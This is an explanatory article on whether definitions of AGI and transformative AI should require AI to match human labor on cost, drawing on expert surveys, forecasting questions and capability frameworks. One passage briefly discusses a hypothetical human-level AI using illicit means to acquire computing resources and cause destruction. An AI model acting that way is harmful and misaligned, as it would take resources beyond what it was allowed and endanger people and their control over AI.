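# Cost parity with human labor in definitions of AGI and transformative AI

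## Human-level at any cost and human-level at human cost

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work. There is no single agreed definition. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks, meaning things like analysing data, writing and programming, as opposed to physical work. METR's *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts* gives nearly the same wording as the common one and notes that definitions vary from source to source. (METR is a research organisation that measures what AI models can do.)

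Neither wording includes a limit on cost, so a system could satisfy both and still be extremely expensive to run. Other definitions add a cost condition, under which a system counts only if it does human work for no more than a human would cost. People who write definitions disagree about whether to include this condition. As a result, two forecasters who expect the same machines on the same dates can name different years for AGI, because one of them also requires the cost to fall to the human level.

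The related term "transformative AI" means AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* includes a version in which discoveries made by AI become the main driver of a transition on that scale, though the think tank itself uses the term more loosely, for AI that radically changes welfare, wealth or power. A definition based on impact need not mention price, but price still affects whether any system meets it, since few firms will use AI that costs far more than the people it would replace.

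### Training cost, running cost and cost parity

Training cost is the one-time cost of producing a model. Running cost, also called inference cost, is the cost of the computation that the finished model uses each time it does a piece of work. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) compares selling large language models to selling software, since both have a large upfront cost and then a fairly low cost for each additional customer.

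The running cost of an AI is the part of its cost that most resembles an hourly wage. Training cost can be compared with a wage only once it is divided by the amount of work the model goes on to do. If a model costs $1 billion to train, training adds $1 to the cost of each hour of work over a billion hours, but $1 million per hour over a thousand hours.

Upfront costs alone can determine whether a task is worth automating. Damian Saccocio and Neil Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, describe their group's earlier study of about 1,000 visual tasks across roughly 800 US occupations. At the costs of the time, the tasks worth automating accounted for only 23% of the wages that firms paid for all the tasks studied. A factory that bakes 70 million loaves a year might gain from a camera system that spots spoiled ingredients, but a corner bakery would pay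 about as much to build the same system and save very little labour. General-purpose language models lower this barrier because a firm can buy access to one by the token (a short piece of text, the unit in which companies meter use) without building its own system.

A model's running cost also depends on how long it computes on each question. Developers can often get better answers from the same model by letting it compute for longer, a technique called inference-time scaling. Ord points out that OpenAI charged ten times as much for access to the version of its product that used the most computation. An estimate of what an AI costs is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the task and the quality required.

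Cost parity is therefore the point at which AI does a given piece of work to the same standard as a person, for what the person would charge. Saccocio and Thompson expect this point to arrive "task by task and firm by firm", and they include the cost of reviewing and correcting AI output in the cost of using AI. In their group's newer research, experienced workers graded AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. The most capable models produced work that was usable without changes about two-thirds of the time, so a paid worker still has to find and fix the other third.

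Even for one kind of job, whether AI has reached parity can depend on how much a buyer plans to spend. METR (2026) proposes a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) perform equally well. Agents do better than people on smaller budgets and worse on larger ones. METR illustrates the measure with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it estimates that each further 1% of improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

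A large AI bill is weak evidence about whether AI costs more than human labor. Landymore (2026), in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*, reports that Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, told Axios that his team's computing costs were "far beyond the costs of the employees." This doesn't show that the AI cost more than people would for the same work, because it may have done more work than the employees could have. If a team's AI did twenty times as much work as its employees at a tenth of the price per unit of work, the computing bill would be twice the payroll.

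### The AI Impacts distinction

AI Impacts (2014), a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive and what it might do, gives the clearest early statement of the difference that price makes. Its page on "human-level AI", dated January 2014 and last revised in August 2022, loosely defines the term as AI that can reproduce approximately everything a human can do. The group then asks whether an AI that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year is human-level, or whether it also has to be "human-priced".

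AI Impacts notes that people use "human-level AI" in two senses, and it does not choose between them. The term can mean AI that can reproduce a human at any cost and speed, or AI that can replace a human, meaning it is as cheap as a human and works in the same situations.

At ten billion dollars for a working year of 2,000 hours, the system in the example would cost $5 million an hour. No employer would pay that for an ordinary worker's output, but it is now a plausible research budget. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. A leading developer could therefore afford to run the system for a year. So the any-cost meaning covers systems that a developer might actually run, well before anybody could sell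 their labour.

AI Impacts thought that each meaning suited different questions. It assigned two to the any-cost meaning: how people will respond to human-level AI, and whether such an AI would use illicit means to acquire resources and cause destruction. It assigned three to the human-cost meaning:

- AI replacing people in the labour market
- the economy growing very fast
- legitimate AI development ramping up into an intelligence explosion, a process in which AI improves AI at an accelerating pace

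AI Impacts gives no argument for this sorting, but the reasoning is easy to infer. One working system is enough to alarm a government or the public, however much it costs to run. A system that steals its computing power doesn't pay market rates for it. Replacing workers and speeding up growth, by contrast, take very large numbers of copies, and someone has to find each copy worth paying for. The word "legitimate" in the last item probably implies the same cost condition, since development that covers its own costs needs AI labour worth its price.

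The item about illicit means is the weakest. An AI that needs ten billion dollars' worth of computing a year has to steal on an enormous scale to keep running. Ord makes a related point about human thieves, who would still have to pay a stolen model's high running costs to use it. A high running cost is relevant to the danger, though it doesn't rule it out.

Low cost can't define human-level AI by itself, so a workable cost condition has to be combined with a test of ability. In an example from AI Impacts, AI replaces every hairdresser and gives haircuts that are slightly worse in some respects but very cheap. If that doesn't count as human-level, machines might replace everyone without human-level AI ever having arrived. If it does count, it is hard to exclude existing machines, many of which already make things that buyers prefer to the human-made version. *Superintelligence Reading Group*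 (2014), Katja Grace's discussion notes on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, points out that farm machinery displaced most of the workforce long ago. According to the notes, a test of economic value also fails, because companies will pay more for some microscopes than for a person, and nobody thinks that a microscope has human-level intelligence.

### Why the two could come apart in time

Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, had described the ambiguity in those notes of September 2014: a machine might do tasks as well as a human "at any price", or do them as well at the price of a human, and the immediate social implications would be quite different. Five months later, in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, Grace (2015) added that the any-price machine could plausibly come years before the human-price one, and should arguably be much less exciting economically. People often imagine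 the two events coinciding, which Grace attributed to the lack of a conceptual distinction between them.

That is probably part of the explanation. Ord gives grounds for adding that the assumption looked reasonable for some years. While developers improved their models mainly by spending more on training, one might have expected the first human-level systems to cost much less than human labour. Their owners could then have deployed them immediately at a great profit and spent that money on chips to run more copies. Definitions with and without a cost condition would then have picked out almost the same moment.

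With inference-time scaling, each tenfold increase in the computation a system uses on a task can multiply the price of the task by up to ten. Ord argues that if developers reach human level this way, human-level systems may at first cost more than the equivalent human labour. During that period, researchers could study the systems for safety and demonstrate them to world leaders before the systems had transformed anything.

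AI Impacts concluded that it was hard to make useful inferences about the delay between human-level AI at any cost and human-level AI at human cost, even if hardware kept getting cheaper. It noted that few applications at the time cost more than ten times as much to run as a human, which suggested a short delay. But some did cost more, and an early system might also be much slower than a person. Prices have since dropped quickly, and David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimate the current decline at 13-fold a year.

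Grace's second complaint about "human-level" was that an AI's skills develop at different rates. By the time a system has the full set of human skills, it will be far better than people at many of them, as computers already are at arithmetic. Our World in Data likewise expects even the first "human-level AI" to be quite superhuman in many ways. Costs are also uneven. A machine does arithmetic for a tiny fraction of what a clerk would charge, but the same machine may be slower and more expensive than a person at another task. If a definition requires human cost on every task, AI won't meet it until it matches human cost on the last one, and by then it will have been the cheaper option for much other work for a long time.

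### A system that costs $1,000 an hour

To compare definitions, suppose that a company builds a system that can do any remote job (one that a person could do entirely through a computer) as well as a professional in that job. Running it costs $1,000 for the amount of work that a professional does in an hour, however long the system takes.

Ord's December 2025 essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* measures cost in the same way. Working from a METR chart, Ord puts a human software engineer at about $120 an hour. The AI agents on the chart cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour at their most economical, but much more near the limit of what they could do. OpenAI's o3 reached $350 an hour on tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and it failed half of those. Ord warns that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and may be several times too high.

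At $1,000 an hour, the imagined system costs a little over eight times as much as the engineer. A working year of its labour costs $2 million, while the AI Impacts example costs 5,000 times as much. The table shows how the system fares under each type of definition, at its original price and after a fall to $50 an hour.

| Type of definition | What a system must do to qualify | At $1,000 an hour | At $50 an hour |
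|---|---|---|---|
| With a cost condition | Do human work at or below human cost | Fails for nearly all jobs | Qualifies for jobs that cost an employer $50 an hour or more |
| Ability-only | Do the work, at whatever cost | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| Impact | Bring about a change on the scale of the industrial revolution | Depends on what its buyers do with it | Much likelier to qualify, once firms have adopted it widely |

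The bottom row is marked "Depends" because the system's effect would depend on the work it did. A budget of $40 billion a year, about what Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure at an annual rate, would buy 20,000 working years from the system. Using those years for ordinary office work would barely affect the economy, but using them for research that the world's best scientists have no time for, or to make the system itself cheaper, might matter a great deal and might also lower the $1,000 price.

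## Definitions that require human cost or less

People attached a price to human-level AI long before anyone wrote a formal cost condition. In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about 10 trillion operations a second to match a human brain. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. In a 1998 paper, he raised the requirement tenfold and expected cheap machines to meet it in the 2020s. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil put the requirement at 10,000 trillion operations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by around 2020, but thought the software to match human intelligence would take until 2029.

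Moravec cared more about when such machines would become cheap than about when the first one would appear, because he doubted that anyone would use an expensive machine to imitate a single person when real people were plentiful and much cheaper. By 1998 the largest supercomputers were already close to the estimated power of a brain, but they cost tens of millions of dollars each. He expected them to keep running physics simulations, which had no cheaper substitute, while AI research waited for prices to fall.

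This prediction was wrong about research, since AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on computing without waiting for it to cost less than a human salary. It still describes an ordinary employer accurately.

### The employer's decision

An employer will replace a worker with a machine only if the machine can do the job at an acceptable cost. *The Economic Advantage of Computer Vision Over Human Labor*, a 2023 MIT thesis by Maja Svanberg, likewise starts from the premise that deploying a technology is ultimately an economic decision.

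If "AGI" is meant to mark the point when machines can replace human labor, its definition has to include price. A system that costs $1,000 an hour could count as AGI under a definition based only on ability, but companies that pay engineers $120 an hour would still have good reason to keep them. A government that timed its unemployment policy to the arrival of AGI under that definition would act too early, possibly by years.

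This argument is good for one purpose, but someone who wants the term to mark a danger or a scientific achievement can accept all of it and still leave cost out of the definition.

One objection to including cost in a definition of AGI is that licensing laws, customers who prefer people, and inertia also slow the replacement of workers by capable machines, and hardly anyone wants to include those in the definition. The best reply is probably that these are obstacles to adopting a machine that would already pay for itself, whereas cost determines whether such a machine is possible. The best-known definition with a cost condition also separates cost from obstacles to adoption.

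### "Better and more cheaply than human workers"

Katja Grace and colleagues used a definition of this kind for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in their surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, defines HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ..." The survey also asked respondents to ignore aspects of tasks in which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as being accepted on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption."

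"Unaided" rules out a machine whose work a person has to check and repair. "Every task" includes physical work, such as wiring houses and performing surgery, which goes beyond the cognitive work in most definitions of AGI. "Better and more cheaply" is stricter than cost parity because the machine must beat workers on both quality and price. A system that matched a worker on both would not qualify, and neither would one that was slightly worse at a hundredth of the price.

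Under the instruction about feasibility, a machine can count even if nobody has bought or built it. The surveys' related question on whole occupations refers to machines that "could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply. The cost is therefore that of a hypothetical machine. The wording doesn't specify whether this cost includes development, or whose wages it must be lower than.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the most recent of these surveys, conducted in October 2023. The paper came out in a journal in October 2025. The respondents were 2,778 researchers who had published in the previous year at any of six leading AI venues. Each gave three pairs of years and probabilities, estimating either the years for fixed probabilities or the probabilities for fixed years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers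 and averaged the curves.

The survey asked 1,714 participants about HLMI and 774 about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the year in which the averaged forecast reaches a 50% probability.

| Survey | Participants | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
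| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Both questions contain the same words about cost, so the need for cheap machines to replace people in real jobs can't explain why the second column is later. Respondents might have taken those words seriously in one question and skimmed over them in the other, but nothing in the results suggests that. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines that met the HLMI definition would seem to have automated every occupation already, or to be very close.

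Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. If both questions describe the same event, it is a framing effect. They also point out that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who answered about full automation had first considered four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about the hardest cases may well have led them to give later dates. Grace, Stewart and colleagues report in their 2024 preprint that the largest group of answers named jobs in computing and mathematics. They add that respondents might have pictured physical work when thinking of occupations but not tasks, or might have answered about adoption despite the instruction.

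The question format also made a large difference. People asked for the probability of HLMI by fixed years gave it a 50% chance within 34 years, while people asked for the year at which HLMI would reach fixed probabilities put the same chance at 17 years. Since a change unrelated to the definition can double the forecast, we can't tell from these surveys how many years a cost condition adds. To find out, someone would have to ask two random groups the same question with and without the words "and more cheaply".

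The forecasts are also three years old. The HLMI date in the 2023 survey was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, so a new survey might well give quite different dates.

### The same name without the price

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had used the name "high-level machine intelligence" earlier, in a questionnaire they sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They defined HLMI as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The definition had no cost condition, so the $1,000-an-hour system might qualify, depending on how many professions it covered. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI by some time between 2040 and 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

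The similarity between that range and the 2047 date from Grace's survey is weak evidence that experts agreed for a decade, because the later respondents were dating a much harder target. Machines had to do every task rather than most professions, perform better than humans rather than equally well, and cost less. The respondents differed too. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents were leading experts in AI by citation count, and that the largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on artificial general intelligence. Any of these other differences could hide the effect of the cost condition or be mistaken for it.

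A definition can also allow AI to cost more than human labor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which AGI had to be commercially available, and its inference could cost up to five times as much as equivalent human labor. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it also had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median predicted year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction).

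If a definition allows AI to cost up to five times as much as human labor, an AI could cost up to $600 an hour for the work of a $120-an-hour engineer. A system that costs $1,000 an hour would still fail the definition for that job, but most employers wouldn't pay $600 for $120 worth of work either. The higher cap makes sense if the aim is to exclude extremely expensive demonstrations without requiring AI to cost less than human labor.

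### Any job for $25 an hour

In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-making organisation tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, needed a definition that money could depend on. It offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for analysis that changed its mind about AI, including its 20% estimate that someone would develop AGI by 2043. Moving that figure to 10% or 45% would earn $500,000. (FTX went bankrupt soon afterwards, and the prizes became very unlikely to be paid.)

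Nick Beckstead, who wrote the announcement, began with a world in which cheap AI can fully substitute for human labor. In that world, for any person who can do any job, some computer program can do the same job for $25 an hour or less. It needn't be the same program each time, so a large collection of specialised programs would qualify. This world includes companies in which AI does all the work, including management.

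The $25 limit is an absolute price, unlike the condition in the expert surveys, and comes to about $50,000 for a working year of 2,000 hours. To pass, the machine would have to cost a twelfth as much as a lawyer who bills $300 an hour, but it could cost more than a cleaner who earns $15 an hour. At $50 an hour, the imagined system costs much less than an engineer but fails the $25 test for every job.

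Beckstead counted AGI as developed once AI systems powered a "comparably profound transformation", in economic terms or otherwise, to the one that the $25 world would bring. The $25 price helps set the size of the change required, but no system has to meet it. AI systems that did research for $200 an hour would count if they sped up science enough to transform the economy to the same degree. Beckstead thought that AI which automated scientific and technological progress would probably qualify even if it couldn't do 100% of jobs, and gave emotional support as an example of work it might not cover.

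Human extinction, or a drastic and lasting loss of humanity's potential, met the definition automatically, regardless of cost. This seems right, since the Future Fund was worried about losing control of AI as well as about growth. But it means that one of the most quoted cost figures in this debate comes from a definition based on impact. Some readers have treated $25 an hour as a separate requirement and estimated the probability of meeting it, which is stricter than what Beckstead wrote.

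### Trading price against speed

Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* is a question on a prediction market, a site where users bet on future events. Its creator wanted to capture truly human-level mental intelligence and settled on a drop-in remote worker, an AI that a company could use in place of a remote employee. The creator acknowledged that the rules were unfinished and warned people not to trade until they had asked enough questions, but some traded anyway.

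One of those questions was about an AGI that was "obscenely slow and expensive" to run. The creator answered that an AI doesn't count if it is slower than a human and costs more than hiring one at market rates. An AI that is slower but sufficiently cheaper, or more expensive but sufficiently faster, could count, though the creator had no fixed threshold. In every case, it has to "commonly make sense" to use the artificial worker rather than hire a person.

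This fits the employer's argument better than a bare price limit does, because employers pay extra for speed. The $1,000-an-hour system would cost $40,000 for a week of an engineer's work, against $4,800 for the engineer. If it took longer than a week, nobody would want it. If it finished in ten minutes, a bank whose payment system had just gone down might gladly pay that. Most remote work isn't that urgent, so the system would probably still fail the "commonly" test, but because of how employers value time rather than because of a price limit.

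In April 2025 the creator proposed a further test, in which anyone hiring a remote worker would prefer the AI, leaving aside legal, ethical and public-relations reasons for wanting a person. An employer could do better only by paying far more for a rare, exceptional worker or by saving money on someone barely literate. The creator said AI should cover almost all of the Pareto frontier, meaning the combinations of price and quality that no other option beats on both. The creator also praised a Google DeepMind paper that defines AGI by levels of performance, so it is uncertain how much price would count in a final ruling.

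That ruling may also affect another Manifold question, on whether AGI will arrive before 2028. In November 2025 a moderator made the year-by-year market the baseline for that question. If the year-by-year market resolves with no AGI before 2028, the other question also resolves to "no".

### What happened with computer vision

If the employer's argument is right, machines will sometimes be able to do a job for years without taking it over. Computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, is a good field in which to test this. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the MIT study that produced the 23% figure in the previous section.

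"Beyond AI Exposure" identifies 414 tasks in businesses outside farming that a vision system might do, drawn from a US government database of nearly 20,000 work tasks. (Saccocio and Thompson's later description of the study gives a higher, rounded number.) The researchers asked people who knew each task how accurate a worker had to be, then estimated the cost of building a system that accurate and running it for five years. They counted a task as worth automating at a given firm if the system cost less than five years of pay for the time workers spent on the task. Because the system had to match the worker's accuracy, the comparison depended only on cost.

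About 36% of jobs included at least one task that vision systems could potentially do, but only 8% included one that was worth automating. The potential tasks made up 1.6% of all compensation, and those worth automating made up 0.4%. In the small bakery example, five bakers earning $48,000 each spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients, so a perfect machine would save roughly $14,000 a year. The standard system in the study cost $1,765,000 to engineer and $242,840 a year to maintain. Even with free data, free computing and a very small engineering team, the share of potential tasks worth automating reached only 49%.

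At the prices that Svanberg and colleagues used, the computing needed to run the model cost about 40 cents for each hour of human work it replaced, which they regarded as an upper bound. These systems would have passed any cost condition based only on inference, including the Forecasting Research Institute's, but they were too expensive to build. So a cost condition meant to track what employers do has to include development and setup, at least when each firm needs its own system.

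The study models what firms would gain rather than recording what they did. Two comparisons with real data give it some support. Svanberg and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 6% of US firms used AI-related technologies and that these firms were disproportionately large, which is consistent with the cost argument. Their measures also explained 10.9% of the variation in unemployment risk across occupations between 2010 and 2020, slightly more than the best earlier measure.

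A bigger problem is that the result may not carry over to AGI. Firms had to adapt vision models to their own products and places. An AGI would need much less adapting, and its developer could spread the upfront cost over the whole economy. Svanberg and colleagues calculated that if a single system could do every instance of a task nationwide, automation would be cost-effective for tasks that make up 88% of the compensation. They doubted that vendors could reach that scale soon, because firms are slow to change suppliers and often keep their data private. They also noted that language seems to carry over between settings much better than vision does. For a general system that works from the first day, 88% is probably the better guide, and the delay between ability and adoption could be much shorter than it was for vision.

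*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same MIT group, drops the assumption that a firm must automate all of a task or none of it, and lets each firm choose how accurate a system to buy. If workers cost *W* for a task, a share *v* of the task is visual, and AI takes over a share *r* of the visual part, the firm pays *W* × (1 − *vr*) for labor, plus the cost of the AI. Raising *r* saves labor at a fairly steady rate, but each gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so the firm stops when the next improvement would cost more than it saves.

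Suppose a firm spends $1 million on labor for a task, and half of that labor is visual work. A system that handles 80% of the visual work would save $400,000, so the firm should buy it if it costs $250,000. Automating the remaining 20% would save another $100,000. If the extra accuracy needed would cost $500,000, the firm should leave that work to people.

Using 420 tasks and a survey of 3,778 people with relevant expertise, Li and colleagues found that about 11% of the pay for vision-exposed tasks was for work that individual firms would find attractive to automate. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier 23%, which counted each worthwhile task in full. Most of the saving came from partial automation, which Li and colleagues expect to remain the cheapest arrangement for many tasks in the long run.

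If they are right, the definition in the expert surveys can exclude much of the replacement it was meant to cover. In the example, the firm has cut its labor bill by 40%, yet the machine hasn't done the task unaided. The same could happen in thousands of occupations, with large effects on employment, before any of them met the definition of full automation. Adding a price to a definition brings it closer to the employer's actual decision, but much of the replacement can still go uncounted if the machine must work alone.

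## Definitions that test ability alone

The main practical argument for leaving cost out of a definition is that ability alone is easier to test. An evaluator can check whether an AI can write a working program by giving it the task and running the result. Checking whether the AI is cheaper than a programmer also requires a price for the computing, a programmer's wage and an estimate of how long the programmer would have taken, and people can dispute each of those figures.

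Another argument for testing ability alone is that a system's price can change while the system stays the same. On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model it had announced a month earlier, by 80% (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). Three weeks later, a post on OpenAI's developer forum announced that the larger GPT-5.6 Sol would cost over 20% less for the next three months (VeitB, 2026, *20% price reduction for GPT 5.6 Sol*). The price of a million output tokens fell from $30 to $20.

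Suppose a definition requires AI to do an hour's work for no more than a $50 wage, and Sol needs 2 million output tokens to do that work. Excluding the smaller charge for input, the work costs $60 at the old price, so Sol fails. The same model qualifies on the first day of the promotion, when the work costs $40, and fails again if the old price returns.

Prices also go up. *OpenRouter in November 2026* (overfeed.news, 2026) tracked 374 paid models on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, and counted 252 price changes in one month, including 123 increases. About half of the changes returned a model to a price it had had within the previous 30 days. Most models (83%) stayed at the same price all month.

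This argument is correct but easy to overrate. If the cost of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, then a 20% price cut is worth about one month of ordinary progress, and an 80% cut is worth seven or eight months. Forecasts of AGI differ by decades. A definition can also refer to the first time that AI meets the price, so that later increases don't matter, or to the cost of the computing, which doesn't depend on promotions. (Outsiders would have to estimate that cost, since companies rarely publish it.)

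Ability isn't perfectly fixed either. With inference-time scaling, the same model might fail a test on a budget of $10 and pass it on a budget of $10,000. An ability-only definition deals with this by allowing any budget. That makes the definition stable, but it also means that a system can qualify at a price nobody would pay for its work. (Some theories of intelligence count the efficient use of resources as part of intelligence, which is a different reason to care about cost.)

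### Four tests and no budget

About 1,900 people have made forecasts on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a question on an online forecasting platform. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the prediction market, gives the criteria in full. A single AI system has to do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges, who can exchange text, images and audio with it, do their best to unmask it as a machine
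- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, when someone gives it suitable robot hardware and written instructions
- average at least 90% on a large set of exam-style questions from many fields
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS, with only its first answer to each one counting

The system must also be "unified", able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress while it builds the car. This requirement is meant to exclude a combination of four specialised programs. The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system, when its developers credibly state that it meets the criteria, or when the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote that it does.

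None of these criteria limits cost or requires the system to be for sale. One demonstration each is enough for the Turing test and the car. The imagined system from earlier, at $1,000 an hour, could take the Turing test for $2,000. AI Impacts' example of a machine costing ten billion dollars a year could take it for $10 million, which its developer would probably pay for the publicity. The $1,000-an-hour system might still fail on the car, since it can do any remote job but may have no skill with robot hands. The Metaculus question is stricter in this respect than most definitions of AGI, which leave out physical work.

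In February 2025, the estimate on Metaculus was April 2030, according to an older copy of the page. It had slipped to September 2032 by March 2026, when Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* saved another copy. In October 2026, the median was November 2030, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The question was still open in early December 2026, with an estimate of April 15, 2030, about the same as in February 2025 despite nearly two years of rapid progress.

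The criteria have also changed slightly. Manifold's copy requires a 90% average and at least 75% accuracy in every subject of the exam, while the March 2026 copy requires only the 90% average. A system with one very weak subject could fail under the first wording and pass under the second, so a definition that sets no price can also become easier to meet without any system improving.

### Potential and deployment

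Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024, in *Position*) sets several thresholds, grading AI by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. A general system is "Competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, "Expert" at the 90th percentile and "Exceptional" at the 99th. A general system that outperforms everyone is a superintelligence. Performance on each task is compared with that of people who have the relevant skill, so an AI's written English is measured against that of fluent, literate adults. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" best matches most earlier ideas of AGI. They put the leading chatbots of September 2023 one level lower, at "Emerging".

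One of the six principles in Morris and colleagues' framework is to judge a system by its potential, not its deployment. A system counts if someone shows that it can do the required tasks at the required level, even if nobody ever puts it to work. On this view, a definition could require that AI be capable of replacing some share of workers, but shouldn't require that it has done so. Morris and colleagues reason that requiring deployment would introduce legal, social, ethical and safety hurdles unrelated to the technology.

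Neither that list nor the levels include cost. The $1,000-an-hour system would probably be a Competent AGI at its original price, and cutting the price to $50 wouldn't change its level.

A definition of AGI based on potential rather than deployment can still include a cost condition. Morris and colleagues argue well against requiring deployment, but they give no argument against requiring low cost. Katja Grace's surveys told experts to ignore adoption and still required machines to be cheaper than workers, so the machines only had to be able to do the work cheaply. Price is partly technical, since it depends on how much computing the system needs, and partly commercial, since the seller decides what to charge. Morris and colleagues also accept a definition based on being "capable of substituting for labor", and an economist could reasonably think that this already includes price.

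Cost also affects the predictions attached to each level in "Levels of AGI". The paper predicts that Expert AGI will displace jobs as more industries reach the point where machines can substitute for people. Few industries would reach that point if the system cost $1,000 an hour, however expert it was. A government using the levels to prepare for unemployment would also need to know the system's price.

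*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper, proposes a way to do the testing. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks to an AI and to a representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school, and would keep the tasks private so that developers couldn't train on them. The resulting profile would show what share of those adults the AI outperforms on each faculty.

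Burnell and colleagues want people and AI to have the same instructions and tools, but they don't set a budget for either. They would also measure speed, since a system that can fix a bug in a minute is far more useful than one that needs six hours. By the same reasoning, a system that fixes the bug for $1 is much more useful than one that charges $10,000, but price isn't among the extra characteristics they discuss.

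### A score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. They turn this into a score using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from more than a century of research on cognitive tests. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, each containing narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems on ten broad abilities, worth 10 points each, and a system with all 100 points is an AGI.

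They then split the points within each ability. In mathematics, for instance, arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus are worth 2 points each. Long-term memory storage has 4 points for making associations (such as remembering the name of someone the user introduced yesterday), 3 for remembering the gist of stories and films, and 3 for exact recall. The table shows the scores they gave two OpenAI models.

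| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

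These scores don't describe current AI. AI has improved a great deal since GPT-5, but in August 2026 the definition's website still listed only these two models.

The total can also mislead, because a system could score 90 and still have no long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues point this out and recommend looking at the whole profile. They chose to weight the abilities equally, and people assess the tasks by hand, so two careful graders could give the same system different scores. Testing ability directly therefore still involves some judgment, though probably less than estimating what a system's labor would cost across the whole economy.

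None of the points in Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score depend on price. They say that their definition is about "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and that the score doesn't directly predict automation. They leave out economic value partly because the iPhone has earned billions of dollars without being generally intelligent.

"A Definition of AGI" has a separate term, "Replacement AI," for AI that performs almost all tasks more effectively and affordably than humans, so that human labor becomes economically obsolete. The paper also lists other kinds of AI, including AI that can cause a pandemic and AI that can do all of AI research by itself. According to the paper, some kinds of strategically important AI might come before AGI and some after it.

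Having two names lets people discuss either event without arguing over which one deserves to be called AGI. But the definitions differ in more than price. Replacement AI has to do physical tasks, which AGI doesn't, and it has to outperform people, while AGI only has to match them. If the price of the $1,000-an-hour system fell to $5 an hour, it would undercut nearly every office worker in a rich country, but it wouldn't be Replacement AI until machines could also do physical work such as repairing roofs. Hendrycks and colleagues have no name for a cheap AGI that doesn't meet the other requirements for Replacement AI.

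One of their arguments does involve cost. They object that developers make up for the lack of long-term memory by having a model read huge amounts of text each time, such as an entire codebase. They think this workaround hides the weakness, partly because it is inefficient and requires costly computation. Their main objection is about ability, since the workaround breaks down on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. But if it succeeded on every memory test at great expense, it would have to receive full marks under a strict ability-only definition.

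### Asking about price separately

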